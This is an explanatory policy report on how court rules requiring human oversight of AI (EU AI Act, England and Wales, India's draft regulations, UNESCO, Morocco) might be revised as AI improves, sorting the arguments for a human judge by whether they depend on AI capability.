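# When and how to revise human-oversight requirements for AI in courts as AI improves

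## AI in courts and the human oversight that rules now require

Courts in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work. Some tools simply transcribe recordings of hearings. Others are large language models, systems that generate text on request, which can read a case file and draft the judgment. Bodies that write rules for courts have tended to require, for all of these tools, that a human judge check the output and make the decision.

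Human oversight means arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can disregard, correct or stop it. Some reasons for requiring it concern AI's failings. For example, language models have invented precedents, and lawyers have cited them in court. Other reasons would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. Because AI is improving quickly, rule-makers need to know how much of an oversight rule is based on failings that may disappear, and what to do if they do. Recalibration means changing the amount or kind of oversight a rule requires because the facts behind the rule have changed. It can increase oversight as well as reduce it, since a system that performs worse in use than it did in testing needs more checking.

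### What AI does in courts

The risk score is perhaps the most disputed use of AI in courts. It is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is, for example, to miss a court date or commit another offence. Some jurisdictions have used such scores in bail decisions, and critics object to hidden biases and a lack of transparency, according to Hindustan Times' *What Supreme Court’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts mean*.

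Most of the newer tools work on text. The judiciary of England and Wales has piloted tools for summarising, transcribing and redacting documents, building chronologies and rewriting material in accessible language, according to Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026). The UK's Ministry of Justice will also test assistants for Crown Court judges that analyse case material, research the law and identify cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The Indian Supreme Court's translation tool, SUVAS, had produced more than 83,000 translations in 18 languages by 2025, according to a speech by Chief Justice Surya Kant reported in ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). Tools that draft judgments go furthest, because a full draft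 contains a proposed outcome.

Risk scores, summaries and draft judgments are decision support, meaning AI output that a judge uses in reaching a decision. In AI adjudication, the system's output is itself the binding decision, whether or not it can later be appealed to a human. The South African judge Ingrid Opperman drew much the same distinction in FJL v TGO, separating AI that assists a judge from AI that serves as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance" (quoted in ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*). The word "verifier" matters because a judge who has a second AI system check the first one's draft, and then signs it, has delegated the final check as well as the drafting.

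A hypothetical court handles 20,000 small money claims a year over unpaid invoices, withheld deposits and faulty goods. For each claim, an AI system reads the claim form, the defence and the documents, and drafts a decision with reasons. A judge then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it, which makes the system decision support. If the court sent the same drafts straight to the parties as binding decisions, and a judge saw only the cases that someone appealed, it would be AI adjudication, even though the software is the same. The distinction depends on whose output binds the parties, not on how much of the work the AI did, so a judge who signs every draft unread is still, in form, using decision support.

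### Three forms of oversight

Rules that call for "human oversight" can mean quite different arrangements. The small-claims court described above uses a judge-in-the-loop, meaning that the judge deciding the case reviews each AI output and accepts, changes or rejects it. Reviewing 20,000 drafts a year takes about 3,300 hours at ten minutes each, roughly the working time of two judges, and 10,000 hours at half an hour each.

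In another arrangement, a judge monitors the flow of cases and can intervene. The court might hold each AI draft for two days and then issue it automatically unless the judge stopped it. This is already a form of AI adjudication, however attentive the judge, because a draft that nobody stopped would bind the parties.

Under institutional oversight, a court body tests the system across many cases and can order corrections or withdraw the system. It might, for example, have judges decide a random sample of cases afresh each quarter without seeing the system's drafts. The body can then discover that the system rejects tenants' claims slightly too often, which no judge could see from one file, but it can do little for a tenant whose claim fell outside the sample. A court can combine the arrangements, as several of the rules below do.

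What a judge has to do in judge-in-the-loop review also varies a good deal. Sir Colin Birss, now the senior judge responsible for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. In remarks quoted by the news site Legal Cheek, he explained that the tool did a task "which I knew the answer" to, so he could easily recognise an acceptable text. By contrast, a judge in the small-claims court sees the draft first and has to work out whether it is right while already looking at an answer.

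### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a general law on AI whose duties mostly depend on what a system is for. Apart from bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which are subject to requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts, as well as similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

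Article 6(3) then exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already finished, or only do preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published worked examples for courts.

| Court tool | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
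| Drafting a judgment from the facts, submissions and case law | Yes | It helps the judge both to interpret facts and law and to apply the law |
| Drafting small-claims decisions or undisputed payment orders from structured data and templates | Yes | It is too close to the decision for any exception |
| Extracting facts from similar claims, finding earlier decisions and proposing text for the new one | Yes | The functions count together; fact extraction alone could escape as preparatory |
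| Selecting precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Yes | It influences the decision |
| Searching case law by keyword or area of law | No | It is a search engine |
| Transcribing hearings | No | It involves no analysis; a tool that also selected the key arguments could be different |
| Building a chronology from the evidence | No | It organises material without evaluating it |
| Sorting incoming claims by type | No, by exception | The task is narrow or preparatory; recommendations on admissibility would make it high-risk |
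| Checking a judge's finished draft for factual questions left open | No, by exception | It improves completed human work, so long as it does not suggest answers |
| Assigning cases by workload and specialism | No | It is ancillary administration |

The answer for the small-claims court is very clear, because the Commission describes almost exactly its system and rules out every exception. The Commission's help site for the Act presents these examples without labelling the guidelines as draft or final, so anyone relying on them should confirm their status first. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts, because the EU's Court of Justice has the authority to interpret the Act.

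In the examples, whether a tool is high-risk depends on how close it comes to the outcome of the case, and hardly at all on its accuracy. A transcription tool is not high-risk, even though the Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. A drafting tool is high-risk, and would remain so even if the court's supplier cut its error rate to almost nothing.

#### What Articles 14 and 26 demand

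Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results;
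- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These are abilities. Nothing in the list obliges a judge to approve each output before it takes effect, and a rule-maker who reads Article 14 as a signature requirement is reading something into it. (The Act does have a rule of that type, in Article 14(5), which requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. It does not extend to courts.)

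Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use, which leaves room to recalibrate them. If the small-claims system made fewer errors, the risk would fall and lighter measures might be enough. If the court stopped requiring a signature, the system's autonomy would rise and the same provision would call for stronger measures of another kind, even if the error rate stayed the same. Context can also raise or lower the oversight needed, because the same software may handle both an undisputed €200 invoice and a contested claim that could cost a family its savings. Article 14(3) does not specify an error rate or a method for measuring one.

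Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the court. The court must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system's operation, and if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervising authority. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. A court that relied on signatures alone would not meet these duties, because monitoring requires somebody to look at the system as a whole, which is at least a rudimentary form of institutional oversight.

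#### Recital 61

The Act's strongest statement about judges is in recital 61, part of the explanatory preamble. According to the recital, AI may support judges' decision-making power or their independence but should not replace it, and the final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but create no duties on their own, and Article 5's list of prohibited practices does not mention AI adjudication. Whether a court could lawfully introduce AI adjudication depends heavily on other law, including the right to a fair trial.

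In the recital, the legislators justified the high-risk classification by "the risks of potential biases, errors and opacity", which better systems might reduce. They gave no such reason for the sentence about human-driven decisions and attached no condition to it. The term "human-driven" is also vague. A judge who signs 80 drafts a day presumably satisfies it. It is debatable whether a panel of judges satisfies it by setting the rules for a class of claims, sampling the results and hearing every appeal.

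None of these duties binds the small-claims court yet. For the uses listed in Annex III, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of the original date of 2 August 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the problems with implementation to late technical standards and late national arrangements for governance and for assessing compliance. The delay was not based on the performance of AI, but it means that when Article 14 first applies to a court, the systems will be more than three years newer than those available when the Act entered into force in August 2024.

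### England and Wales

The judiciary of England and Wales already has a stricter rule than any in Article 14. Birss issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 9 October, shortly before taking office as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. Its opening paragraphs commit the courts to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to the passage that Rose quotes, no AI output may enter judicial work unless the responsible judge has "reviewed, verified and approved" it, and that judge stays fully accountable. Legal Cheek quotes a further rule that AI may neither decide the outcome of a case nor "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion".

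For the small-claims court, this means 20,000 reviews a year with no exceptions, and it may require more than review. A judge who reads a complete draft, finds it persuasive and signs it has reviewed and approved it, but one can fairly ask whose reasoning the judgment contains. None of the pilots the judiciary lists involves drafting decisions, so the statement may not have had to address this question.

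There is also institutional oversight by a steering group under the lead AI judge, which assesses the legal, ethical, operational and security issues before any new product or use can go ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. The pilots also measured how much human checking the tools needed. The uniform rule is therefore a little odd, since the judiciary set the same level of checking for every tool after gathering evidence on how much different tools require.

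Most of the reasons in the position statement are not tied to present AI. Judicial independence, public confidence and the integrity of the administration of justice would matter as much with a flawless system. But the companion guidance for judges, dated 31 October 2025 and reproduced by EIN, an immigration-law information service, tells them to verify AI output because it may be inaccurate and may include invented cases. The judiciary has also undertaken to keep its approach under review as the technology develops, and not all its senior members expect the current position to last. Sir Geoffrey Vos, Birss's predecessor, has said that the public is likely to accept decisions made by AI in time, as Legal Cheek notes.

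### India's draft regulations

India's draft rules are longer and more finely graded. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) went out for public comment on 3 June, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft on 24 November. They would cover every court and tribunal in the country once the relevant chief justices brought them into force.

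Regulation 4 of the draft requires that the use of AI "at all times remain strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority", and allows only judicial officers to determine questions of law, fact and justice. Regulation 20 prohibits judicial outcomes reached by algorithmic decision-making alone and requires a "Human-in-the-Loop" for every adjudicatory function, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). The draft defines that term as mandatory human review, supervision and verification of the system's outputs, with the final decision and the responsibility resting with a human. ABP Live's *When Can Lawyers Use AI?* reports that the draft would also remove risk scores from all court processes, including bail.

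Regulation 8 makes AI output advisory and requires the officer using it to take reasonable care to verify it first. A judge could not excuse a plainly wrong decision by pointing to the system's opacity or to a hallucination (a plausible but false output). The verification requirement has two exceptions. Tools used only for administration need no case-by-case verification once an official secretariat has certified their "established reliability". The responsible officer may also skip verification in a particular instance if they record their reasons in writing.

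That last exception is hard to reconcile with the rest. The exception for certified tools is expressly limited to administrative work, but the one for written reasons has no such limit. On its face, it would let a judge in the small-claims court note a reason and sign a draft without verifying it, even though the definition of "Human-in-the-Loop" makes verification mandatory. Regulation 20 should prevail because it is the more specific rule for adjudication, but the drafters should resolve the conflict before the text becomes final.

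The certification route is more relevant to recalibration because it ties the amount of human checking to proven performance. Once a tool is shown to be reliable, the duty to check each output ends. Regulation 9 similarly makes a system's continued use depend on the findings of periodic audits. For adjudication, however, the words "at all times" rule out a lighter requirement for better systems. Chief Justice Kant, speaking about the draft in October, said that AI "can never replace judicial acumen or decision-making". Yet the draft also responds to a specific problem with recent AI, since The Pioneer links the draft to judges' alarm at non-existent case law, some of which had influenced judgments.

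### UNESCO's guidelines and a Moroccan circular

On 4 December 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, launched non-binding guidelines in London for the use of AI in courts. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*, countries can use them as a benchmark for their own standards. They contain 15 principles, including human oversight and auditability, and recommendations for judicial organisations and individual judges. Judges should let AI support human judgment but not replace it, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's summary, *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. This is much less definite than the English duty to approve every output, and a court could probably meet it with any of several arrangements.

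The guidelines respond both to the failings of present AI and to users' lack of training. Digital Watch mentions a UK High Court case in which false AI-generated arguments led to delay, extra costs and fines. OlarteMoure gives survey figures showing that 44% of judicial operators already used AI tools, while only 9% had received any training. Better models would presumably invent fewer arguments, but judges would still lack training, and an untrained judge may check a reliable system no better than an unreliable one.

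On 30 November 2026, Morocco's Supreme Council of the Judiciary issued a circular telling judges not to treat AI as an absolute basis for any decision "at this stage", iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules* reports. Judges must check every law and precedent that an AI system produces against official sources. The council's reasons included invented precedents and its lack of control over the data behind commercial systems. These interim rules for commercial tools apply until the judiciary has its own AI system, built on court files, current legislation and the precedents of the country's highest court. The council has given no launch date for that system and, in the circular as reported, no level of accuracy it must reach first. The council also insisted, without any time limit, that AI's role must remain auxiliary.

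## Which reasons for a human judge depend on what AI can do

These rules have different reasons behind them, and sometimes a single institution gives more than one. In England and Wales, for example, better AI could remove the judiciary's worry about invented cases without addressing its concern about independence. Rule-makers therefore have to separate the reasons before deciding whether progress in AI justifies changing a rule.

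Reasons for human oversight are capability-dependent when they weaken as AI gets better at the task, and capability-independent when they would hold even if AI made no errors. To audit a rule, the rule-maker lists every reason its drafters gave in the preamble, consultation papers and launch speeches, and sorts each into one of these two groups.

"No errors" needs a careful definition, because legal questions do not always have one right answer. In *Some Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*, the arbitrator and international judge Doug Jones asks what accuracy could even mean for such questions. For the audit, suppose that every draft in the small-claims court gets the facts and the law right, and reaches a result that a careful judge with unlimited time could properly have reached. If any deduction between €150 and €250 would be reasonable for a damaged carpet, any figure in that range counts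 as correct. Suppose also that the reasons given in each draft are the ones that actually produced the result. The court does not have such a system, but imagining one shows which reasons for a human judge would remain even if AI had every advantage that accuracy could bring.

Some reasons can mean more than one thing and must be split before the test can be applied. "Public confidence" may mean that people would distrust a court whose AI makes mistakes, or that they would dislike being judged by a machine however well it performed. "Accountability" may mean finding out why a decision went wrong, or having a person who takes responsibility for it.

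A reason can pass the test and still be a weak one. For example, drafters might require a human judge to protect judges' jobs. That reason would still apply if AI were perfect, but it should carry little weight with a tenant waiting for a deposit.

### What the human is there to do

Rules often require a human without stating what the human should accomplish. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, set out nine roles that a rule-maker might have in mind:

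- corrective: fixing errors, adjusting a general answer to an unusual case and countering bias;
- resilience: taking over, or stopping the system, when it fails;
- justificatory: giving reasons for the decision;
- dignitary: showing respect for the person affected;
- accountability: being someone to hold liable or to blame;
- stand-in: serving as proof that somebody did something about the risks of automation;
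- friction: slowing the process down;
- "warm body": keeping a job for a human;
- interface: helping people to use the system.

In the small-claims court, an error-free system would remove the need for the corrective role and most of the resilience role. Even a perfect system can lose power or be hacked, and the court would then need judges who could decide a claim from scratch. That is a reason to keep some practised judges in reserve, but not to have anyone read 20,000 drafts. A helpful clerk could fill the interface role, and a compulsory delay could provide the friction. The stand-in role should be dropped, because it describes a rule whose drafters never decided what they wanted the human for. The justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles are harder to dismiss.

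The corrective role can be very valuable today. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of benefit fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong. The error rate was much lower, though still very bad at 44%, where a human had reviewed the case.

Crootof and colleagues also warn against what engineers call a MABA-MABA list, after "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". Putting a person next to an AI creates a new system with faults of its own, such as a reviewer who gets used to agreeing with the AI. A regulator who adds a person because people handle odd facts better than AI may therefore not get the best of both. The case for human review requires both a failing of AI and evidence that the review fixes it.

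### Failings that better AI could remove

The clearest reasons for a human judge that depend on what AI can do are that AI gets facts wrong, misstates the law and invents citations. These problems could be fixed at different times. For example, a program that looks up every citation in an official database could catch invented cases without any change to the language model.

AI may also keep making errors in one country after it has stopped making them in another. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, discussed this problem in a report to the General Assembly (United Nations, 2025). AI translates some languages much less reliably than others, especially those with little text online, and many states have not fully digitised their laws and judgments. A court whose precedents exist mainly on paper gains little from a model's success with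 American law.

Whether bias is a reason to require a human judge depends on what AI can do. *JustEva* (2025), a toolkit for testing the fairness of language models on legal tasks, revealed significant deficiencies in the models of the time. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* argues that the problem is structural, because models trained on past judgments inherit and sometimes amplify the biases in those judgments. If so, bias will be hard to remove. But a court can still measure whether its system treats tenants worse than landlords in comparable cases, and a system that did not would meet the objection.

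Jones argues against accepting even a small remaining bias. A society that uses a system with a measured bias of 1% or 2% knowingly subjects people to prejudice, Jones says, whereas a human judge is only potentially biased. But judges' biases can also be measured across many cases, and society would then be knowingly subjecting people to those too. Jones's reasoning therefore implies that a court could make its judges fairer than its AI by refusing to study their biases.

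*Explanation.* Many AI systems cannot reliably explain how they reached a result. Jones illustrates the problem with a judge who decides hard cases by rolling a die and then writes a judgment to fit. Even if the judgment were flawless, the practice would be repugnant because the stated reasons played no part in the decision. The same objection applies to a language model that picks a winner and then composes a justification. The objection would no longer apply if tests showed that the stated reasons determined the outcome, for instance because removing a fact the draft relied on changed the result whenever it should.

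*New facts and new law.* Crootof and colleagues described algorithms in 2023 as brittle, quickly failing when a task differed slightly from those they were built for. A rule-maker should test that claim on current systems before repeating it. Jones argues that algorithmic prediction relies on the past and that its wide adoption could ossify the law, which a single ruling can change overnight. This is a fair criticism of tools that predict a case's outcome from past outcomes, but it is weaker against a language model that can read last week's ruling along with the case file. But if the objection is that only certain people may develop the law, it concerns authority, and improvements in AI will not resolve it.

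A more ambitious argument is that AI will probably never be able to do a judge's job. On this view, judging takes the social skills to question witnesses and weigh what they say, the legal skills to interpret and apply rules, and the ability to justify the result. Language models produce text that resembles a judgment, but they don't understand the world the text describes, and a text counts as a judgment because of the thinking that produced it. More data and computing power would therefore not be enough.

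But suppose that a later system did acquire the skills. It questions witnesses well, notices what is odd about a case and reaches sound results on facts unlike any it has met. Someone who had objected only to the missing skills would have to withdraw the objection. Someone who still objected, because no performance by a machine could amount to understanding, would now be making a claim about what kind of being may judge. That claim may be right, but no test of AI could confirm or refute it, so it belongs among the capability-independent reasons and needs a defence there. (The American law professor Eugene Volokh sidesteps the matter in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) by judging AI opinions on whether they persuade.)

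The skills also matter more in some cases than in others. For example, a judge does not need to read a witness's manner to decide a claim over an unpaid invoice on documents alone.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that algorithms are not ready to handle the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people, and "might never be able to". This is a forecast about capability, so a rule-maker can accept it as a reason to require a human judge now and keep checking whether it holds. They also observe that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output, so even a rule-maker who shares their doubts about AI has reason to doubt human review, the usual remedy.

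### Jones's perfect AI

Jones argues that the law should keep its human element whatever AI achieves, and imagines two versions of a "perfect AI" to make the case. One answers every legal question as a human might, but by imitation. The other completely reproduces a human mind and reaches its answers by the same steps a human would.

Jones argues against the imitator by comparing a court order to an apology. An apology is a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something, and it fails if a phone sent the message by accident. A court order is a weightier act because it justifies using state power against a person. Jones argues that it has this force because it reflects society's intention through its proxy, the judge.

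Yet some court orders already take effect without a judge having intended them individually. In England's Online Civil Money Claims service, an algorithm orders the instalments when a defendant admits a debt and asks for time to pay (Meliniotis, *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, 2026). A judge reconsiders the order if a party asks. The order presumably binds because the law gives it effect, so whatever society intended is in the law that set up the service. This is a modest precedent, since the defendant has already admitted owing the money, but it suggests that authority to decide comes from the law and that a legislature could give it to an AI system, within constitutional limits. Legal authority is therefore a reason for a human judge that more accurate AI cannot remove, though legislation might.

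Jones also argues that a judgment is valid partly because the judge could have decided the other way. Some AI systems have a setting that adds randomness, but a system that chose the less obvious answer in every hundredth case would not be exercising judgment. That is right about random choice, but an error-free system would depart from the usual answer only when the case called for it.

Independence is a better reason than either of these. Farooqui's *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") discusses Marcin Górski's view that an algorithmic court could never be truly independent, because it lacks a judge's conscience and autonomy. Independence also depends on who controls the system. If the supplier or the justice ministry could alter the small-claims system overnight, the court would not be independent of them, even if every decision so far had been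 correct. The remedy is to change who controls the system and its updates. In a statement reproduced in Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use*, Satterthwaite similarly insists that the judicial branch be responsible for adopting any innovation that might affect judges' decisions.

Meliniotis points out that human biases vary from one decision-maker to the next, while a single AI system repeats the same tendencies everywhere. Perfect accuracy does not fully solve this, because the law sometimes allows a range of answers. Where it allows a deduction of anything from €150 to €250, twenty judges will spread their decisions across the range, but one system may always choose €240. Some people, including landlords, would welcome the consistency, but tenants could reasonably ask who chose a figure so near the top of the range.

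Jones has more trouble objecting to the complete copy of a human mind. Jones sees no obvious criticism of its ability to understand law or exercise common sense, but answers that people would still mistrust it, from an intuition that may be "irrational or unjustifiably anthropocentric". Jones sees nothing wrong with law being centred on humans, because it exists to regulate human conduct. But that does not mean people must apply every part of it. Anyone arguing for a human judge has to identify something that the person being judged would lose without one.

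### Someone to answer for the decision

Meliniotis, who writes about construction disputes in England, thinks autonomous AI tribunals would lack a responsible author. Meliniotis calls today's malfunctions "a short-lived objection" to such tribunals, and sees the lasting requirement as a person who can own the result as their judgment and answer for it. Answering for it means putting one's name to the decision and being open to criticism, not paying damages, from which judges are generally immune.

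Even if the system makes no errors, there is still something to answer for. The losing party can want a person to defend the choice of €240 over €160, and cannot tell from a single case that the system is error-free. In reply to those who point out that human judges are opaque and often rationalise afterwards, Meliniotis argues that a judge can still hold an office, regard its norms as binding, take criticism and act differently next time, and that this is enough for the law's purposes.

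This argument passes the test, but it supports less than the rules usually assume. A judge who has ten minutes for each draft may have little influence on the decision they sign. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human can legitimately be responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the human becomes what other scholars have called a "liability sponge" or a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame and protecting the people who designed, bought or deployed the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns against scapegoating people for failures that are often outside their control.

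Answerability therefore requires either that the judge really review the decisions or that someone else answer for them. A senior judge might, for example, approve the small-claims system, set its limits, publish its results and answer for all of its decisions. This would probably not satisfy Meliniotis, who calls it a legal fiction to hold a developer or an institution responsible. But Meliniotis also accepts that machine output may merit enforcement once a person adopts it and takes responsibility for it, and worries that a decision-maker who relies on AI drafts will become an editor or a "mere publisher" rather than an author. A judge who skims and signs is arguably closer to a publisher than is a senior judge who has studied how the system decides a thousand claims.

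### Being judged by a person

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a weaker and a stronger form of the argument from dignity. In the weaker form, a human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering a person's circumstances or letting them contest a decision. A sufficiently good AI system might do these things too, so the force of this form depends largely on what AI can do. In the stronger form, a decision by a machine reduces a person to an object, and human involvement is itself a mark of respect, so the argument would still apply however accurate AI became.

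Whether eliminating errors would answer the complaint that an AI system cannot "hear" a litigant depends on what hearing means. If it means considering each of the litigant's arguments and replying to it, an error-free system would do so, perhaps more thoroughly than a judge with 80 files to finish. If it means that a conscious being has listened, the system would have to be conscious, and its error rate is not evidence of whether it is.

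Aziz Huq, an American law professor, rejects a general right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq considers several grounds for such a right, including accuracy, participation, the giving of reasons and the effects on other people, and finds each inadequate. Huq argues that people should instead have a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Huq finds no intrinsic moral objection to automated government decisions but would limit them on technical and practical grounds. If Huq is right, almost every reason for a human judge depends on what AI can do.

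Huq also points out in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* that human review can make decisions less accurate. For example, if mostly wealthy parents appeal against the correct low grades an automated system gave their children, and human reviewers give in to them, the grades become less accurate overall. The small-claims court could have the same problem if landlords with lawyers challenged far more decisions than tenants did.

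Someone who defends human judges on grounds of dignity can reply that errors aren't all that matters, and that respect for persons may be worth a few more of them. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it must say how many more errors they would accept and who would bear them. A tenant who waits two years to recover a deposit because the court has too few judges can also complain of disrespect.

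Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), looked for a defence of human judgment that would still hold as AI improves. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should also be subject to judgment. A judge who orders a defendant to pay a debt could later be sued for one. An AI system cannot fall into debt, so it can never be in the defendant's position. The argument does not depend on human judges being wiser or kinder than AI.

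Role reversal is often theoretical, since few senior judges will face eviction over €600 of arrears. Still, the judge is subject to the same law and the same courts, which is not trivial. One could also object that the legislators who authorised an AI court, and the judges who supervised it, would be subject to its decisions like anyone else. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that none of those people decided this defendant's case. Neither the dignity argument nor the role-reversal argument applies equally to all 20,000 claims. When one company sues another over an invoice, neither party has a personal dignity to offend or a home to lose, so both arguments are much weaker than in a claim against a tenant.

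### The right to a human judge

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, but it does not specify that the tribunal must be human. Farooqui argues that this requirement is implicit because the drafters assumed it in 1950, and that treaties or national laws should now make it explicit. Farooqui also notes that European courts have not yet faced a case about an AI judge.

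The drafters' assumption does not settle whether Article 6 requires a human tribunal, since they presumably also assumed paper files. Lefley, in *AI in the Courtroom*, bases the argument for a human tribunal on human dignity. On this reading, Article 6 protects people from dehumanisation, which includes not being heard and not being subject to human judgment or empathy. Lefley concludes that this "strongly suggests" the need to keep human judges at the core of the process. The right to a human judge therefore gives legal form to the reasons already discussed more than it adds a new one. But if a court adopted Lefley's reading, the right would bind even a rule-maker who found those reasons unconvincing.

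How much it would require is unclear. Farooqui proposes that a human judge must make or confirm every final decision, but would also tolerate "automated preliminary decisions" in small money claims if human review were available on request. On the second view, people have a right to reach a human judge but need not all start with one. Farooqui concedes that if AI became as good as human judges, human review would become "a very symbolic formality", though still worth keeping for trust and accountability. This concession damages the case for requiring review, because judges have no reason to spend 3,300 hours a year reading drafts as a formality.

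Satterthwaite's position may also permit some AI decisions. An independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge", according to the statement in Scoop. The United Nations report adds that people who bring small claims may depend heavily on the money and "should not be required to forfeit the right to human adjudication". Sending all 20,000 claims to an AI system with no way to reach a human judge would clearly violate this, but offering an AI decision to parties who wanted one might not.

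In his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Sir Geoffrey Vos suggested that many personal injury claimants might prefer an AI to set their damages on well-established principles rather than wait two years for a judge to reach a similar figure (Vos 2025). This option would be even more attractive if they could appeal to a human judge. Vos also raised the question of amending the Convention to protect people's human rights as AI advances.

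Letting people choose between an AI and a human judge answers the dignity objection fairly well, provided the choice is real. If the AI route takes two days and the human route two years, a claimant who needs the money for next month's rent has not freely given up a human judge. Nor can a claimant waive the defendant's right to one. The small-claims court would therefore need both parties' consent, and a wait for a human judge short enough to make that option worth choosing.

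### Public acceptance

People's willingness to accept AI in court is a third class of reason, because it can change while the technology stays the same. It deserves weight because courts depend on the losing side accepting the result. It is easy to confuse with the other two classes, but "the public would not accept it" is a claim about public opinion that surveys can test.

People tend to see AI judges as somewhat less fair than human judges. In an experiment reported by Innovation Origins, human judges scored an average of 4.4 out of 7 for procedural fairness and AI judges slightly under 4. Participants considered an AI proceeding with a hearing and an interpretable decision as fair as a human proceeding with neither.

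*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether adding a human removes the difference. In two experiments with a total of 7,651 participants, people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. NJB's seminar notice about the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, adds that the researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

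Across the two experiments, the hybrid procedure eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human did very little checking. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

A human who adds no real check can make a procedure seem fair, at least to people judging from a description. Litigants who have just lost their own case may be harder to satisfy. Still, the finding makes public approval much weaker evidence for judge-in-the-loop review. If brief and thorough review seem equally fair, a survey that finds the small-claims court acceptable can't show whether its judges catch mistakes. Because ratings differ between groups, a high average score could also hide distrust among the people who appear in the court most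 often.

Public acceptance may well grow. The Regulatory Review suggests that the public's preference for human decisions could fade over time, and Vos expects the same. Some of the resistance comes from not knowing how well algorithms perform, and publishing results could reduce it. Some is a moral reaction or a wish to stay in control, which good results may not change. People also tend to forgive a machine's mistake less readily than a human's, so one notorious error could destroy confidence in a system even if its error rate had not changed. Public acceptance is therefore more useful for deciding when and how to introduce a change than whether the change is justified.

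### The reasons sorted

The table applies the test to the main reasons for a human judge. For reasons that don't depend on what AI can do, the last column mostly lists changes in law or institutional design, because performance data cannot settle whether those reasons still apply.

| Reason for a human judge | Class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts, wrong law, invented citations | Capability-dependent | Error rates on the court's own cases, broken down by language and type of claim |
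| Bias | Capability-dependent | Comparisons of outcomes for similar parties, made for the AI system and for judges |
| Weak explanations | Capability-dependent | Tests showing that the stated reasons determine the result |
| Poor handling of new facts or new law | Capability-dependent | Results on unusual cases and on recently changed law |
| Lack of judicial skills | Capability-dependent, if the claim is about performance | Results on the tasks that need those skills; nothing, if the claim is that no machine can truly understand |
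| System failure or attack | Partly capability-dependent | Reliability and security records; the court still needs a fallback |
| Legal authority | Capability-independent | Legislation, within constitutional limits |
| Independence | Capability-independent | Judicial control over the system and its updates |
| One system's preferences repeated in every case | Capability-independent | Published policies on discretionary questions, set by someone with authority to set them |
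| Answerability | Capability-independent | An arrangement that gives a named person the power, information and time to answer for decisions |
| Dignity, in the stronger form | Capability-independent | No performance data; free consent by both parties weakens it, as does a dispute between companies |
| Role reversal | Capability-independent | No performance data; it is weaker in disputes between companies |
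| Right to a human judge | Legal form of the reasons above | A court ruling or a treaty change |
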